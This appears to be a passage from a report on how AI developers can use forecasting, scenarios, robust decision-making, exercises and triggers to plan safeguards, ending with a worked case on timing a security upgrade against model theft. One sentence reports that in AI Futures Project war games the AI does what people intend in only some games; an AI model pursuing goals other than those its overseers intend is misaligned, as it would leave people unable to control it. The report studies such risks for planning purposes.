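| Group of models | Chance of an incident |
|---|---|
| Those the company chose to delay | 10.3% |
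| Those it didn't delay | 3.5% |
| All models, if it delayed every one | 3.8% |
| All models, if it delayed none | 7.6% |

The last two rows show that delay halves the risk of an incident. But a forecaster who correctly answered "What is the chance of an incident if the company delays?" would say 10.3%, and delay would seem to triple the risk. Statisticians write the forecaster's probability as P(incident | delay). An executive choosing whether to delay needs the kind in the last two rows, which statisticians write as P(incident | do(delay)).

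In a survey, the simplest remedy is to ask forecasters to suppose that a coin toss decides whether the company delays, so they can't infer anything about the model from the delay. In a prediction market, people bet on what the company really does, so this works only if the company makes some of its decisions at random.

Letting the market choose the action doesn't help either. In another of Dynomight's examples, traders bet on two coins, and only the coin with the higher price gets tossed. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and otherwise always lands tails. A trader should prefer A but will pay more for B, because if others discover that B always lands tails, its price will fall, B won't be tossed, and the trader will get the money back.

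Robin Hanson, who proposed using markets this way, replied that prices will converge on whichever estimate wins bets, and that decision-makers should want that estimate. But he had acknowledged in 2013 that prices can mislead when decision-makers know something that traders don't. A developer can reduce this problem by giving its forecasters the same information its executives have.

Conditional forecasts are also hard to score, because only one of the alternatives happens. Sempere points out that if people forecast a disaster assuming nobody takes precautions, and someone then takes them, nobody will learn whether the forecast was right.

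### Conditional trees

A conditional forecast can only be as useful as its condition. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) tested a way to find better conditions. The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. They first asked each person for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Each person then named events at several earlier dates that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would change this estimate a lot. They also said what their new estimate would be after each event. The researchers rewrote the suggestions as 75 precise questions.

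They then ranked the questions by how much the answers would change forecasters' minds on average. A simple version of the calculation is:

expected change = chance of yes × change if yes + chance of no × change if no

Suppose a developer's staff see a 10% chance that someone will steal one of its models in the next two years, and a 10% chance that a rival will report such a theft within six months. A report would raise their estimate to 30%, and the absence of one would lower it to 7.8%. On average, the estimate would move by about 4 percentage points. A benchmark result that is equally likely to move the estimate to 11% or 9% would move it by only 1 point. The company should therefore watch for a report of theft at a rival, even though one is unlikely.

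Eight forecasters compared some of the new questions with the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Among questions resolving by 2030, the new ones were nine times as informative on average. One of the best was whether, by 2030, AI systems would do something like freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's people for over a year.

Those results come from snap judgements of a minute or less per question. The platforms also hadn't chosen their questions to be informative about extinction, so they were a weak baseline. Even the best new question would remove only about 6% of the forecasters' uncertainty. A developer would do better to forecast the outcome its own decision depends on instead of extinction by 2100. It should also write far fewer than 75 questions, since the researchers consider the labour involved the method's main limitation. They didn't require the links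 in their trees to be causal, so an event in a tree can be a warning sign even if preventing it wouldn't make the outcome less likely.

### Scenarios

Scenarios can help a company notice possibilities that nobody would have put into a forecasting question. The best-known user is the oil company Shell, where Pierre Wack led the scenario work in the early 1970s. His first scenarios mostly combined uncertainties that managers already knew about, and gave them little reason to act. He then studied what each oil exporter wanted, and saw that some would soon earn more than they could spend and might prefer to leave oil in the ground. In 1972, he told Shell's top executives that the steady growth they expected would require several miracles at once. Arab exporters cut production in October 1973, and by January the oil price had roughly quadrupled.

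Wack argued in two 1985 *Harvard Business Review* articles that Shell adapted faster than its competitors because its managers had already imagined such a crisis. But he estimated that no more than a third of the company's important decision centres had been acting on the scenarios. Wack was describing his own work, and nobody can know how Shell would have done without it.

Experimental evidence on scenario planning is mixed. Paul Schoemaker found in 1993 that business students gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities after building scenarios, which is useful if people start out overconfident. Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf reported in 2013 that scenario planning improved the quality of students' decisions and made them less sensitive to the wording of the problem. The case was hypothetical, however, so nobody could observe which decisions would have turned out well.

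In 2015, Shardul Phadnis and colleagues tested how scenarios affect working transport planners' views of investments. The planners thought better or worse of an investment depending on how it performed in the scenario they had read, and seeing several scenarios made them prefer more flexible investments. Flexibility is often sensible for a company that doesn't know when powerful AI will arrive. But the result also means that whoever writes the scenarios can influence the decision.

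Vivid stories can also seem more likely than they are. When Philip Tetlock had political experts work through scenarios, some gave probabilities for the possible outcomes that totaled well over 100%. Sempere suspects that scenario planning could be even worse than forecasting for AI, because a company may not notice that none of its scenarios fits what is happening.

In *Foreign Affairs* in 2020, J. Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock proposed combining scenario planning with forecasting. Planners write several scenarios and attach to each a set of short-term forecasting questions whose answers would indicate which scenario is becoming more likely. For example, a developer might think AI progress is equally likely to speed up or stall. It gives OpenAI's agents a 70% chance of passing 60% success on four-to-eight-hour tasks within six months if progress speeds up, and a 20% chance if it stalls.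 If the agents pass that mark, the odds become 70 to 20 in favor of the fast scenario, so its probability rises from 50% to 78%.

Three such signs would raise the odds to 43 to 1 if they were independent. But one new model could produce all three, and then they would be little stronger evidence than a single sign. The questions in a cluster should therefore cover different things, such as research ability, customer demand and chip supply. If every scenario made the actual answers unlikely, the company should write new scenarios.

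### Plans that work in many futures

A company that can't agree on probabilities can look for a plan that does acceptably in nearly every future. Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed a systematic way to do this, called robust decision-making. Analysts simulate a proposed plan in hundreds or thousands of futures, find out what the futures where it fails have in common, change the plan to deal with them, and repeat the process.

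An early user was a water agency in southern California. RAND researchers found that the agency's long-term plan did badly if rainfall dropped sharply, less rain soaked into the ground, and climate change cut its imported water, all at the same time. The agency could see what to monitor without knowing how likely that combination was. This shows that the method can find weaknesses in a real plan, but nobody has run a controlled comparison of whether organisations that use it do better over the following decades.

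The table shows a tiny version for an AI developer, with invented costs that include harm from missing safeguards.

| Plan | Danger in 1 year | Danger in 3 years | Danger in 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build every safeguard now | $900 million | $300 million | $300 million |
| Wait for clear evidence | $2,000 million | $700 million | $50 million |
| Build the slowest parts now and the rest after a warning | $1,000 million | $350 million | $120 million |

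If the company can't afford to lose more than $1 billion, that rules out waiting. The staged plan costs slightly more than building everything now if danger comes soon, and much less if it comes late. An analyst would next look for futures in which the staged plan fails, which are probably those where the warning comes too late. The company could then make the first stage bigger or test its models more often.

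The method can't help with futures that nobody put into the model. The result also depends on the company's limit, since at $950 million only the first plan would be acceptable.

### Exercises

A plan can fail because people don't behave as the planners assumed. Exercises let decision-makers discover this with little at stake. In the game Intelligence Rising, teams play governments and AI companies through several years of AI development. They choose policies, research and secret actions, and facilitators decide what happens next. Players have included students, policymakers and technology staff.

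In a 2024 paper, Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues described what facilitators had learned from 43 games over four years. Races between teams tended to make the game world less stable. Teams often reached international agreements but found them hard to keep. Cybersecurity was crucial, and an unexpected crisis could change everyone's plans. These are impressions from people who helped create the game, so they are better evidence of what players found difficult than of what governments would do.

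The AI Futures Project's exercise takes four hours. It begins after China has stolen the superhuman coder in *AI 2027*, because the group considers this the last point at which its scenario is anywhere close to a robust prediction. Most games end with superintelligence, though the AI does what people intend in only some of them. Every game has had cyberattacks, and a few have escalated to a world war. These results don't show how often such events would happen in reality, since the theft at the start already gives players a reason to attack each other's computers.

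Some evidence suggests that role-playing can improve forecasts. In 2002, Kesten Green compared ways of predicting the outcomes of six real conflicts. People who acted out the conflicts predicted the outcome correctly 64% of the time, against 37% for experts in game theory and 28% for people who used only their judgement. The participants were choosing among a few known outcomes, though, which is much easier than predicting a technology that nobody has built.

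None of this shows that an exercise has changed a decision at an AI developer. The "fire drill" on the research agenda of Anthropic's Institute might produce better evidence, though how to run one is still an open question. Unlike the existing games, it would probably need executives to play themselves, under the company's real rules and without advance notice. Observers could then measure how long it took to reach enough directors for a vote, and see whether everyone agreed on who could stop a training run.

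The same agenda includes questions about where people could intervene to slow an intelligence explosion, who should have that power, and whether companies and governments need something like the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. A drill could test any proposed answer. The main weakness of a drill is that executives may be more willing to stop when stopping has no real consequences. Anthropic could partly check this by comparing executives' decisions in the drill with their decisions in the next real incident.

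### Triggers

A company can easily forget what it learned from an exercise, but a trigger commits it to reconsider its plans when a particular event happens. Sarma and colleagues recommend concrete, observable triggers, such as AI completing software projects that take several weeks or substantially automating more than half of AI research. After either event, planners should revise any plan that assumes a long timeline.

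They also think different decisions should wait for different evidence. Plans to help workers can respond to changes in jobs and wages, but security should respond to a model's demonstrated capabilities, even if it hasn't been released, because thieves can steal a model as soon as it exists.

Sarma and colleagues warn against triggers that automatically set off a response. AI has passed professional exams and beaten benchmarks that people expected to last for years, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. Thresholds are hard to specify in advance, and people argue about what they mean once AI crosses them. This is a good reason not to shut down a company automatically when a model reaches a certain benchmark score. But the milestones may have had little effect on policy partly because nobody had promised to act when AI reached them. Google DeepMind, by contrast, sped up its work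 on safeguards after a model passed an alert threshold that the company had set beforehand.

A sensible compromise is to make the review automatic and give it a default result. For instance, the company starts the safeguard unless a named executive explains in writing why it shouldn't. The executive can still use judgement, but skipping the safeguard takes more effort than starting it.

If Anthropic's index keeps rising in a straight line, Claude would lead more than half of the company's AI research in early 2027. Anthropic could still say that research Claude leads under human supervision isn't "substantially automated". It should decide whether the term covers such research before the index passes half, and preferably have someone outside the company do the measuring.

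More triggers also mean more false alarms. If a company has five independent triggers and each has a 10% chance of going off wrongly in a given quarter, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

A few well-chosen triggers will therefore probably get more attention than a long list.

### A worked case: when to start a security upgrade

This example uses invented numbers. In January 2027, a developer is considering an upgrade that would make its models much harder for well-funded hackers to steal. The upgrade takes 18 months, and the developer expects to need it eventually, so it only has to decide when to start.

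The company can start the upgrade now and finish by the end of June 2028, or wait until April and finish by the end of September. Waiting until April saves $150 million, mainly because engineers can spend longer on research, but it leaves the models without protection from July to September 2028. A smaller upgrade would take only six months, so the company can wait until 2028 to decide on it.

The company asks its forecasters for the chance, *p*, that by July 2028 it will have a model whose theft would cause serious harm. It then asks for the chance that someone will steal such a model during those three months, with and without the upgrade. To avoid the problem with causes, it tells them to suppose that a coin toss decided whether the upgrade was ready. They answer 2.5% with it and 10% without it. The company estimates the loss from a theft at $10 billion, including harm to other people.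 It should start now if:

*p* × (10% − 2.5%) × $10 billion > $150 million, so *p* > 20%

The forecasters put *p* at 12%, which is below the 20% threshold for a $10 billion loss, so the company should wait. If a theft would cost $20 billion, the threshold would be 10% and the company should start now. An executive who disagrees with waiting should probably question the $10 billion estimate before asking for a more exact value of *p*.

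The company should also check its 18-month estimate against similar projects. If those usually took 50% longer than planned, the upgrade would take 27 months, and the three months at stake would be April to June 2029. The chance of having a dangerous model by then might be 25%, in which case the company should start now. In this example, the company's earlier upgrades finished on time, so it keeps the 18-month estimate and waits.

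Next, the company looks for evidence that could change its mind in April. Its forecasters suggest testing whether its next model, which will be ready in March, can complete at least half of the month-long research projects from METR's pilot. Starting in April instead of July would protect the models between October and December 2028.

| Result in March | Chance of this result | Chance of a dangerous model by October 2028 | Decision in April |
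|---|---|---|---|
| At least half the projects | 25% | 30% | Start |
| Fewer than half | 75% | 10% | Wait until July |

Without the test, the chance of a dangerous model would be 15%, and the company would wait. With the test, there is a 25% chance of a result that makes starting worth $225 million at a cost of $150 million, a net gain of $75 million. The test is therefore worth about $19 million (25% of $75 million), and the company should run it if it costs less than that.

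In January, the company writes down the trigger, including the projects, the pass mark and the outside evaluators who will score the results. It makes the head of security responsible for the response and gives her the budget and the right to reassign engineers, since a forecast often goes unused when nobody has the authority to act on it. If the model passes, she starts the upgrade within 14 days unless the chief executive gives the board a written reason not to.

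Scoring begins in April. A common measure is the Brier score:

score = (forecast − outcome)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If the model passes the test, the 25% forecast scores 0.56, and if it fails, the forecast scores 0.06. One score is very little evidence of a forecaster's accuracy, so the company needs to collect dozens before deciding whom to trust. In October 2028, it can score only the forecast of a dangerous model that was conditional on the actual March result, and it must discard the other. If the company has installed the upgrade, it will also never learn how likely a theft would have been without it.

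The company should assess whether the forecast changed its decision separately from whether the forecast was accurate. Before seeing any forecasts in January, each executive writes down when they would start the upgrade. If they all write "July" and the company starts in April because the model passed, their notes are good evidence that the forecast brought the upgrade forward by three months. If they all write "April", the company would probably have started then anyway, however accurate the forecast was.
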